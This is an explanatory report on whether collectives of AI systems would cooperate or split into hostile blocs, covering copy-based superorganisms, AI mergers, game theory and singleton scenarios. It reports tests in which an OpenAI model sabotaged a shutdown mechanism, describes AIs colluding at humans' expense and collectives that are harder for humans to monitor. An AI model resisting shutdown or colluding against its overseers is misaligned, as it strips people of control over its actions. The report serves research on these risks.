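# Would collective machine intelligence be peaceful? Close cooperation among AIs and the "borg versus borg" outcome

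## What the question is and where it came from

Collective machine intelligence is the capacity of many AI systems to think and act as a group. Such groups may cooperate far more closely than people can. An operator can copy an AI exactly, one AI may be able to inspect another's code, and two AIs with different goals might merge into one that pursues a compromise. It is much less clear whether this cooperation would include every AI or happen only within separate groups, leaving a few tightly united groups opposing each other.

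Suppose one company runs ten thousand copies of an AI model to manage its factories, contracts and computer security. The copies share what they learn within seconds, keep no secrets from one another, and would each accept deletion if that helped the rest. A rival company runs ten thousand copies of a different model, which cooperate just as closely. Both groups need the same limited supply of electricity. They could trade, merge, split the supply, or try to disable each other, and close cooperation within each group does not determine which they will do.

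In this report, a collective is a group of agents that coordinate closely enough to act towards shared goals. The borg-versus-borg outcome is a future in which several collectives, each internally united, are hostile to one another. The name comes from the Borg of *Star Trek*, a hive mind that captures members of other species and links them into itself. Whether the machines would be at peace with each other is a separate question from whether that peace would be good for humans. For example, two companies' AIs might avoid a fight by agreeing to divide between themselves the electricity that a city needs.

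### The singularity, and why it might change cooperation

Writers were already discussing machine collectives in the 1990s, alongside the idea of a technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He argued that once such minds drive progress, they can build still more intelligent minds, and each round takes less time than the last. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

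The word "singularity" soon took on grander meanings. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied by reducing the idea to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some more years, and progress after that point would be qualitatively harder to understand than any past advance. He called this a limited notion and said it did not imply that anything becomes infinite. In another message, which Hanson forwarded to a mailing list (*Singularity*, 1998), Vinge added that the two claims leave the form of the post-human world entirely open. Someone can therefore accept Vinge's version of the singularity without having a view on whether the resulting minds would live in peace.

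Vinge thought superhuman minds would relate to each other differently from how humans do. In his 1993 essay, he expected them to communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, and asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged". He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated minds that can communicate only slowly. He also guessed that humans see competition as deadly partly because of their evolutionary past, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

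*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), first given as a talk in December 2025 by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, turned this into a more definite argument. AIs could pass internal states to each other directly, whereas humans have to compress their thoughts into words. They could remember a betrayal for as long as it mattered. They could read each other's internal workings, which would make lying hard. They could also merge, which would leave no separate party to trust or distrust.

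Millidge's main example is the size of empires. Conquered land yields resources, which pay for troops, who conquer more land. The first successful empire still did not take over the world, because a pharaoh has to send a general, who may want to be pharaoh, and appoint tax collectors, who may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If human organisations stay small because coordination is difficult, removing that difficulty should produce much larger ones. Millidge compares this change to the evolution of single cells into animals.

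A cooperation-enabling singularity is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that also removes most of the obstacles to cooperation between agents. It is a stronger assumption than Vinge's, because greater intelligence need not bring cooperation. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, argues that researchers mostly train AIs to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, and that a superintelligence trained this way would probably cooperate badly because its own actions change the world it has to deal with. Millidge sees a different danger in AIs with narrow goals. Humans want many things and can usually find something to trade, but an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have much less to offer each other. The empire argument also gives a reason to expect bigger units, but it takes a further argument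 to show that there would be only one.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma, a small model, to show how two parties can both lose by acting sensibly. Here the players, A and B, are the two collectives that need the same electricity. Each can cooperate by keeping to half of the supply, or defect by sabotaging the other's access. Neither knows the other's choice before making its own. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the player who gets them.

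| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Only the order of the numbers matters. Defecting against a cooperator must score highest, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

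Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* that the two will meet again, and that B cooperates until A first defects, then always defects. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 3/(1 − *p*). If A always defects, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good for A whenever *p* is one half or more. This fails if both players know which round is last, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. Both then defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Millidge expects AIs to be good at cooperating in repeated games, since they have long memories and no natural lifespan. But the calculation also assumes that the victim of a defection survives to retaliate, so a collective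 that could destroy its rival in a single round would face the same incentives as in a one-round game.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes another route to cooperation for players that are very similar. Each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. Cooperating is then the better choice. Decision theorists dispute this reasoning. A critic would say that an agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, and that the agent still gains by defecting whatever the copy does. Even for those who accept the argument, it weakens as the players grow less alike. Ten thousand copies of one model could rely on it among themselves but would have much less reason to rely on it when dealing with a different model.

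### Sandberg's borganisms

In the late 1990s, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg asked in *We, Borg* how one hive mind would treat another. He called such a mind a "borganism", a word he took from a 1996 text by Morrow. It means an organisation of "formerly autonomous beings who have merged their individual wills" into one conscious being. He called the members units because by this definition they are no longer individuals.

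Sandberg saw rough precedents in ant colonies, in multicellular bodies and in the human brain, whose two halves can come into conflict after surgeons cut the connection between them. He treated unity as a matter of degree. Speech and body language carry perhaps 10 to 100 bits per second. The bundle of nerves that joins the halves of the brain could in theory carry about 10 billion, which Sandberg took as a plausible rate for making two units parts of the same mind. Groups between these extremes share their reasons as well as their conclusions, and the borders between their members slowly fade. In a mailing-list message of May 1997, Sandberg doubted that total unity would be best, since broadcasting every thought wastes capacity. If every unit talks to every other, the traffic grows with the square of their number, and past some size the overhead cancels the gain from adding more units.

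The essay is mostly about linked human brains, but Sandberg also considered a borganism that grows from copies of one person. The copies would start with the same values and goals, which he thought a good foundation if the person could get along with himself. They might readily sacrifice themselves, because others like them would survive and the borganism could keep backups. The researcher Carl Shulman later developed this idea, using the term "superorganisms" for collectives whose members will sacrifice themselves for the whole.

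Sandberg was fairly hopeful about meetings between borganisms. Because they consist of communication, they might find it easier to talk to each other than individuals do, and they could link up directly to exchange very complex ideas quickly. He worried that two linked borganisms might fuse when they did not want to, so some units could serve as a "firewall" between them. He was less hopeful about meetings with lone individuals, because a borganism might regard only other borganisms as real inhabitants of the world and see a separate person as little more than a loose unit. Sandberg added that nothing forces a borganism to think this way. In the 1997 message he imagined a friendly one that temporarily absorbs a few individuals because that is the easiest way to talk to them.

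The essay does not discuss two borganisms that want the same thing. Good communication would help them avoid a fight that starts from a misunderstanding. But in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, each player still does better by defecting, however long they talk beforehand, unless something makes their promises binding.

Sandberg ended with the weaknesses of borganisms, several of which affect how stable relations between them would be. Harmful ideas could spread through a closely linked mind like a computer virus, and he doubted that any defence would be perfect. A fast link to another borganism would give such ideas another way in, so a cautious borganism would have to restrict the channel that was supposed to make diplomacy easy. A borganism that suppresses dissent to keep its units in line may also fall into groupthink and lose touch with reality, presumably including its neighbours'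 intentions. Units that can show each other how they reached a view may be less prone to this than human committees. Units that keep some independence may exploit the whole. Sandberg thought the network would be good at tracking who does what, but that some selfish strategies would still escape notice.

He tentatively concluded that borganisms might not out-compete all other ways of life, because single cells and solitary animals remain the norm in nature hundreds of millions of years after multicellular bodies and hives appeared.

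### Four outcomes

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom stressed that it can be good, bad or neutral, and that it may contain many different agents with their own goals. The alternative is a multipolar world, where there are several powerful agents or collectives and none can rule the others.

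| Outcome | Among the machines | For humans |
|---|---|---|
| A good singleton | No effective rivals | Good |
| A bad singleton | No effective rivals | Bad |
| Several collectives at peace | Peace for as long as their agreements hold | Depends on what they have agreed |
| Several collectives at war (borg versus borg) | Hostility between groups, unity within them | Depends on the war, with a high risk to bystanders |

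A singleton and a peaceful multipolar world overlap more than the table suggests. Bostrom allowed that a singleton could arise without a conqueror if every powerful agent adopted the same self-enforcing moral code, and the code was strict enough to coordinate the whole world. Several collectives that followed such a code would be at peace, and by his definition they would also form a singleton. Writers disagree about whether one collective would eventually absorb or outgrow the rest.

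A hostile outcome might also begin before the collectives exist. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states with rival military programmes, each convinced that whoever reaches superhuman intelligence first wins for good. They spy on each other, the race speeds up, and both take very large risks in the final hours. He thought this could be an extinction event.

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of AIs can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In their example, two driving models, one trained to pull over to the right for an ambulance and the other to the left, failed to clear a path for it in 31 of 40 simulations. In conflict, agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate. This covers any outcome in which some agent could have been better off without making another worse off, so it includes both war and overfishing. Collusion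 is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers fixing prices at their customers' expense. In these terms, a borg-versus-borg world has largely overcome miscoordination within each collective but suffers from conflict between them, while collectives that keep the peace at humanity's expense are colluding.

"Borg versus borg" is shorthand with no settled technical meaning, and comparisons with the Borg do not always imply hostility. Millidge uses the Borg as an image of an AI that cooperates too much, in contrast to the killer machines of the *Terminator* films. Loughborough University reports that researchers there and at MIT, Yale and elsewhere also compared networks of AIs that share what they learn to the Borg, and that they expect these networks to bring mainly benefits.

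## How copies of one mind could act as a single organism

The simplest way to build a united collective is to copy one mind. The copies start with the same goals, so at first they have nothing to negotiate. Sandberg guessed that they might readily sacrifice themselves for one another, and Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of copies whose members did so.

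Shulman wrote about brain emulations, software models that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. He cited a technical roadmap that put them within reach by mid-century. His argument rests mainly on an operator's ability to copy, save and delete software, so much of it also applies to AI models. One difference is that an emulation would inherit a human's attachment to staying alive.

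### How competition could favour self-sacrifice

According to this argument, somebody can profit by copying a skilled emulation as long as it earns more than its computer costs to rent. Copying lowers wages and raises hardware prices until an emulation earns just enough to pay for the machine it runs on. A modest advantage in productivity then determines which emulations can keep running. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary emulation produces $10 of work an hour and pays $10 in rent. A rival lineage, meaning a family of copies with a common ancestor, gets $15 of work out of the same machine. It can bid the rent up to $12 and still profit, while the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run.

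Willingness to be deleted could provide that advantage. People work much better when they are rested and undistracted, so an operator could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. He expected larger gains from training, because improvements accumulate. An operator could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to this treatment, while emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape it.

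The same tools would help an operator secure loyalty. Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so the operator can learn about all of them by testing a few in staged situations and inspecting their software. Experience might later change a copy's values, but a copy that accepts deletion after a short working life is deleted before that happens. Members of such a superorganism could also limit their own copying without a court to force them. If an improved emulation multiplies freely, it drives down its own wages and its developers cannot recover what they spent.

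Shulman thought some people already hold views that would lead them to accept all this. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. Someone who agrees might see deleting a copy made last night as no worse than waking up with no memory of last night's party. In a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, a little over a third of philosophers leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer said that the person dies. This is limited support, since the question was about a person's successor, not a second copy living alongside the first. But Shulman did not need everyone to agree with Parfit, since a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

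National laws might forbid superorganisms, but Shulman argued that a country that allowed them could soon overpower one that did not, because economies run by emulations might double in size within weeks. The country that allowed them might also be more willing to fight. He imagined two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other completely in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. The individuals would see that loss as a disaster, but to the superorganisms it would be like the deletions of an ordinary day, because they could use the spoils to build new hardware and fill it with copies.

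This example matters for relations between collectives because fear of casualties helps restrain human states. The example holds only if the saved copies and enough industry survive the retaliation, so a superorganism that kept its backups in a few data centres would still risk losing everything.

### Tyranny and treaties

Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, which could be very bad or very good. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one trusted saved state, perhaps with one officer for every resident, and replace each copy before its views shifted. Such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but it could also set up a permanent totalitarian state or impose values that humans would find objectionable.

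The same ability could help rival superorganisms trust each other. Suppose two of them want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will admit the other's inspectors for fear of spying. They could form joint inspection teams with copies from both lineages, and run each team inside a program whose code both sides can read. Any member could raise the alarm about a violation. Their messages to the outside would be short and public, to prevent hidden codes, and the operators would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so they could not take secrets back to their own side. Shulman thought superorganisms could extend this scheme until they formed a single global order.

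They would have a strong reason to try, because without such an order each lineage would face pressure to adopt any software change that raised output, even at some risk of insanity or altered values. Earlier humans and emulations might consider the eventual population worthless. Shulman therefore suggested selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, so that whatever formed later would keep more of human values. However, the treaty scheme takes time to set up, and the surprise attack in his other example would be most tempting before the inspectors arrive.

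### Hamilton's rule

Biologists use a short formula to work out when natural selection favours helping a relative. According to Hamilton's rule, which dates from 1964, a helping behaviour spreads when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both measured by their effect on reproduction. Relatedness, *r*, measures how genetically similar the two are, compared with the average for the population.

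Exact copies have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, so selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Giving up 10 units of fitness is worthwhile if another copy gains 11. For full siblings *r* is 0.5, so the recipient must gain more than twice what the helper loses, or more than 20 in this example. Between unrelated individuals *r* is 0, and no benefit is large enough.

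Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested this on simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a wall. For each item delivered, a robot could keep the reward or share it among the other seven. Each robot's 33 "genes" set the connections in its small neural network, and robots that collected more reward were more likely to pass their genes on. The researchers ran 20 populations for 500 generations at each combination of five levels of relatedness (*r*), from strangers to clones, and five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*). Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and stayed rare when it was smaller. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with their own clones also evolved to help each other often, while robots paired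 with strangers helped less than they would have by chance.

If AIs reproduced under similar conditions, selection would therefore favour a lot of help within a lineage and none between lineages. This lack of help would not lead to attacks without some further cause, such as a shortage of electricity.

The analogy also assumes that selection has had time to work. Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour spreads over many generations, and a mind that has just been copied for the first time has no such history. It may value itself and care little about its lineage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, calls a goal "indexical" if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend reaches the top. Two perfect copies would be rivals, despite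 their identical psychologies, if each wanted to own the same house.

The article illustrates the difference between two agents and one with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, they are two agents, and punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty. If each is happy as long as either of them succeeds, they behave as one agent, and Anna will confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free. Nobody can tell from their genes which kind of twins they are.

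Shulman gave a partial answer using the example of a mind, A, that plans to make two copies of itself, B and C, and cares equally about both. A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other, so even a fairly selfish A has a reason to train them to do so beforehand. But A can only do this if it controls the training. The company that trains an AI model usually decides how many copies to run based on what customers will pay for, which does not by itself select for copies that make sacrifices for each other.

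### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, who had been writing about the economics of emulations since 1994, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, an October 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that copies who share values can coordinate somewhat better, but did not think this would lead to a group the size of a civilisation.

One of Hanson's objections was that shared values do not guarantee coordination and are not its only source. The two driving models that failed to clear a path for an ambulance, for example, had the same goal. He also doubted that values would be easy to keep shared. He thought Shulman pictured them as a small file that any number of minds could use, but in a large mind they may be hard to separate from everything else. As parts of a system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of work. Values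 are more alike within a brain than within a species, and more alike within a firm than within a nation.

Hanson saw another drawback in using brief copies of a single version. Copies that work at different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. The version best on average may be worse at every task than a specialist. Evolution and culture have long shaped humans to fit into loyal teams, so pushing further by testing for extreme loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

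Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Such an agreement requires much less than devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies would take little extra effort. Hanson concluded that there is "no coordinate-by-values free lunch".

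In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson compared copies to family clans. Relatives who live and work together for generations cooperate well, but industrial economies had to weaken clans because clans favour their own members and keep people from moving to the jobs that suit them. For the same reasons, he expected firms and cities of emulations to be wary of relying on any one clan of copies. He was confident that copies would accept short lives. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book *The Age of Em*, he expects emulations to create "spurs" of themselves that may run for only a couple of hours and then end, in a society more communal than ours.

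A commenter on the reply to Shulman pointed out that whether copies form a superorganism depends on which values they share. Copies that all believe the individual comes first will not form much of one, while copies that all put the group's needs above their own lives can disagree about everything else and still do so. Commenters on the clan post questioned whether cooperation and specialisation have to conflict. One suggested that designers might separate an AI's goals from its skills, so that related AIs could keep their goals fixed and trade skills with outsiders, much as bacteria of one clone pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Another argued that cooperation outside the clan is what makes specialisation possible, and that new technology could increase cooperation inside and outside the clan.

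Hanson's case is strongest for an economy with working courts, because contracts need someone to enforce them. Two powers that can destroy each other may have no such enforcer. Hanson granted that coordination can bring huge gains in war, and Shulman's example of the surprise attack falls under that exception. Hanson's argument about scale also leaves room for conflict. If copies coordinate better within moderately sized groups but not across the whole world, there will be several such groups, and peace between them will depend on the property rules that Hanson takes for granted.

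### How copies drift apart

Copies start to diverge as soon as they begin work. Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of one model that do not pool what they learn. After a month, one has been bargaining with a supplier and another has been looking for intruders. They may disagree about what the company should do even if both want it to prosper. Each copy's choices also predict the other's less reliably, which weakens the argument that a copy should cooperate because its double will make the same choice.

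Instructions can divide copies faster than memories do. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to haggle over a price, the two copies have opposed tasks from the first message. *The Pando Problem* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, is named after a grove of some 47,000 genetically identical aspens on one root system. Kulveit notes that one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can support very different characters. For example, the weights behind Anthropic's helpful Claude could also produce a sneaky character, whom Kulveit calls Fraud.

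An operator can restore unity by resetting the copies, as Shulman proposed, but this erases what they have learned. If a copy needs two hours to learn a customer's affairs and the operator resets it every ten hours, it spends a fifth of its time relearning them. The operator could save a new state after the copy has learned them, but would then have a different saved state for each customer and would have to check that they all still share the same goals. Sharing memories frequently would slow the drift but require more communication. A collective therefore has to give up some unity, some local knowledge or some capacity, and the best balance probably varies with the work.

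### From emulations to AI models

AI companies already run many copies of each model at once. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this would continue with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a human. Even if developers trained only one AGI, they would have strong incentives to copy it and let the copies share what they discover. Ngo called the group of copies a collective AGI and compared it with a single AGI that could do the same amount of work.

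He thought the collective would probably be less goal-directed, because its members might have different goals. But competition between members could also make the whole group more dangerous, as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. A collective could redesign its rules for working together more easily than a single mind could redesign its parts. Humans might find it harder to retrain, because it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result. If the members have to communicate in a standard language, humans may find them easier to monitor, though a collective need not keep its messages slow or readable.

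A reader of Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and listed degrees of similarity. Two AIs might be identical down to the last bit, have the same network and some shared memories, or have the same network but no shared memories. They might also have different networks that descend from a common ancestor in training, or that only have a similar design. The word "copies" could refer to several of these, and the case for automatic cooperation is much stronger for AIs that are identical or nearly so.

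The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to business in his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or a whole team that works well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Patel expects this to remove the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue aims other than the firm's. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learn, perhaps by editing its own weights.

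If that worked, it would answer Hanson's objection that specialists' knowledge is hard to combine. Patel gave the essay only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right about how such firms would operate. He also argued that one firm might not take over the economy, because internal planning needs an outside test of success, which profits and losses now provide, and a firm that grows too large may lose touch with that test. Even fully united copies might not serve their owners. Patel added in a footnote that the principal-agent problem would get worse in one place, between the AIs who run the firm and the human shareholders, who know little about what happens inside.

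Arbel and colleagues don't assume that copies are loyal to each other, but they still expect united companies. They propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. An AI manager that needs the company's money and computing power for its goals will share control only with AIs it trusts to have the same goals, and it will test new assistants before giving them authority. Companies that do this badly will lose their resources and close. This adds property rights to Shulman's selection argument and makes each company a separate collective. Copies of the same model could be rivals if they worked for different companies, while AIs built on different models could work together in the same company.

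Some evidence suggests that current models treat copies as relevant to their own survival. In a law article, Arbel and colleagues cite tests by the research group Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interest to their copies. But the effect was fairly small, and such a dramatic warning might change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

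Kulveit suspects that similar AIs will find it hard to be real opponents. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence. You know too much about what each hand will do, so it is much easier to stage a fight than to have one. If two companies use the same model to bargain with each other, the negotiation might also be staged, and they might end up with a price that neither would have accepted from a human negotiator.

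## How AIs with different goals could merge

Unlike two copies of one model, AIs built by rival companies may start with different goals. They could still become one agent by replacing themselves with a new AI that pursues a compromise between their goals. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared this with the choice facing two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but lose more to the principal-agent problem, losses that economists call agency costs.

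Dai thought AIs could merge without lasting agency costs. They would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The original AIs would only need to check the new one while building it, whereas a company has to supervise its managers for as long as it employs them. Dai suggested that, if this is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

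He also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. But this process might stop when only two large, united collectives, or "borgs", remain, because no third party would be left. Voluntary agreements would then have produced two borgs that cannot trust each other.

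### A worked example

Suppose collectives A and B together have enough electricity for only one of three large projects. The numbers are illustrative. The last two columns show the weighted average that a merged agent would try to maximise.

| Project | Value to A | Value to B | Average with equal weights | Average with 0.8 on A, 0.2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
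| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the AIs fight, the winner builds its favourite project, but the war destroys 30 per cent of the prize, so the winner gets 7 out of 10 and the loser gets nothing. At even odds, each side expects 3.5. A merged agent that weighted both sides' goals equally would choose Z and give each side 7, twice what it expects from war.

Now suppose A is stronger and would win with probability 0.8, so war is worth 5.6 to A and 1.4 to B. Setting the weights by each side's chance of winning fails in this case. With a weight of 0.8 on A, the merged agent chooses X and B gets nothing, so B would rather fight, which is worth 1.4 to it. The LessWrong entry *value handshakes* quotes an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that describes a merger with similar weights. In the essay, two superintelligences, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, avoid the losses of war by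 merging into a mind that shares both sets of values in proportion to their strength or their chance of victory.

A weight of 0.2 does not give B a fifth of the benefits, because the merged agent picks the project with the highest weighted average and B's weight is too small to change the choice. The weights have to leave each side better off than fighting would. Any weight on A between 0.3 and 0.7 makes the merged agent choose Z, which both sides prefer to war.

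A might still object that Z gives it no reward for being stronger. They could agree on a lottery in which the merged agent builds X with probability *q* and Z otherwise. A would expect 7 + 3*q* and B 7 − 7*q*. B does better than by fighting as long as *q* is below 0.8. If *q* is one half, A expects 8.5 and B expects 3.5.

A merger can remove the need for a court to enforce the agreement, but the two sides still have to bargain over how to divide the gains, because many values of *q* would satisfy both. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch pointed out that a player may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. If B convinced A that a war would be an even match, B could credibly refuse any lottery with *q* above 0.5.

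### When a weighted average fails

Two months after his first message, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) described cases in which two AIs would refuse to merge even though both could gain from cooperating. In one, an AI scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. Another AI has the same goal for staples. They cannot both succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their scores would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

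Both AIs might accept a coin toss, but the merged AI would have no reason to toss the coin. In standard decision theory, a gamble between two outcomes is never better than the better of the two. The AIs would therefore have to build the toss into their agreement. In Critch's model, the machine can do this by drawing a random number at the start that permanently determines which plan it follows.

Different beliefs cause another problem. In Dai's example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs a dollar, which they value at 2, and the contents are worth 3 to each of them. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, more than the dollar is worth. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 45 per cent and expect only 1.35. It would leave the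 safe shut, so neither AI would agree to the merger.

Critch worked out what a merged agent should do when its makers disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake as red, while Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will show green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split. Critch proved that a robot cannot follow this plan if it keeps fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities.

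According to his theorem, if an agreement can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, it must judge each side's interests by that side's own beliefs. It must also give more weight over time to whichever side better predicts what the machine observes. The proof assumes that the sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has evidence that Alice hasn't seen, she may want to give up some control of the machine in exchange for that evidence.

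For rival collectives, this would mean agreeing in advance that the worse forecaster will lose influence. A collective that had secretly kept some weapons could back out when it lost influence, so the merger would be safest if both sides handed over all their assets.

### What a merger requires

The AIs would first need goals that they could write down and verify. If A believed B's false report that Y was worth 20 to B, a merged agent with equal weights would score Y at 10 and Z at 7. It would choose Y, and A would get nothing. A would therefore want to inspect B's workings, or see a proof about B's program, before agreeing to any weights.

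They would also need a successor they could trust. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during construction than to verify what code an existing AI is running. The law professor Peter Salib gives reasons to doubt that the check would be easy in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that an AI building a more capable AI faces much the same danger as humans do, because the new system may not pursue the goal its maker intended.

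Copying the goal exactly does not solve this if the goal is indexical, meaning that it refers to the AI that holds it. In Salib's example, an AI that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself builds a better AI with the same goal. The new AI gets credit only for its own paperclips, so it gains by eliminating its maker. Salib expects AIs of roughly human ability to recognise such risks and prefer to delay improvements until they can solve them. A merged AI need not be smarter than its makers, which should make it easier to check. But it would control everything they own, so they might be unable to correct a mistake.

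The last requirement is a handover in which neither side can cheat. If A transfers its factories first, B can keep its own and attack a weakened opponent. They could instead program the new AI to act entirely for A if B fails to transfer its assets, and entirely for B if A fails to. Neither would then lose by going first. They could also transfer assets in small steps, with each side stopping if the other does. Both methods work less well for assets that are hard to divide or easy to hide, such as knowledge of a flaw in the other side's computer security.

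Some AIs might meet all these conditions and still be unable to merge because of how humans designed them. Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* discusses corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work. He thought such an AI could not merge with one that refused human correction, since the merged AI could not both accept and refuse correction. If merging brings a large advantage, safer AIs might be left outside the strongest collectives. Dai therefore argued that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with others.

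### AIs without an explicit utility function

Dai's proposal is easiest to imagine for an AI whose goal is a separate piece of code. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2015) explains which preferences a utility function can represent. They must be complete, meaning the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Without these properties, the agent may have no most preferred outcome, and a merger would have no definite utility function to average.

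Researchers disagree about how closely today's language models fit this description. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared models' choices between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had fewer circular preferences and made choices that a utility function predicted more accurately. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, varying the statements being compared to see whether the models' preferences carried over to new cases. The models were less coherent than the earlier work suggested, and larger ones were not always more coherent. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 per cent for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent.

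Even a perfect score would not make a merger possible. Researchers can fit a utility function to a model's answers without finding any part of the model that contains it. A rival could copy the fitted function into a new AI, but the rival would know only that the function matched the model's answers so far, and the model might behave differently when it controlled a power station.

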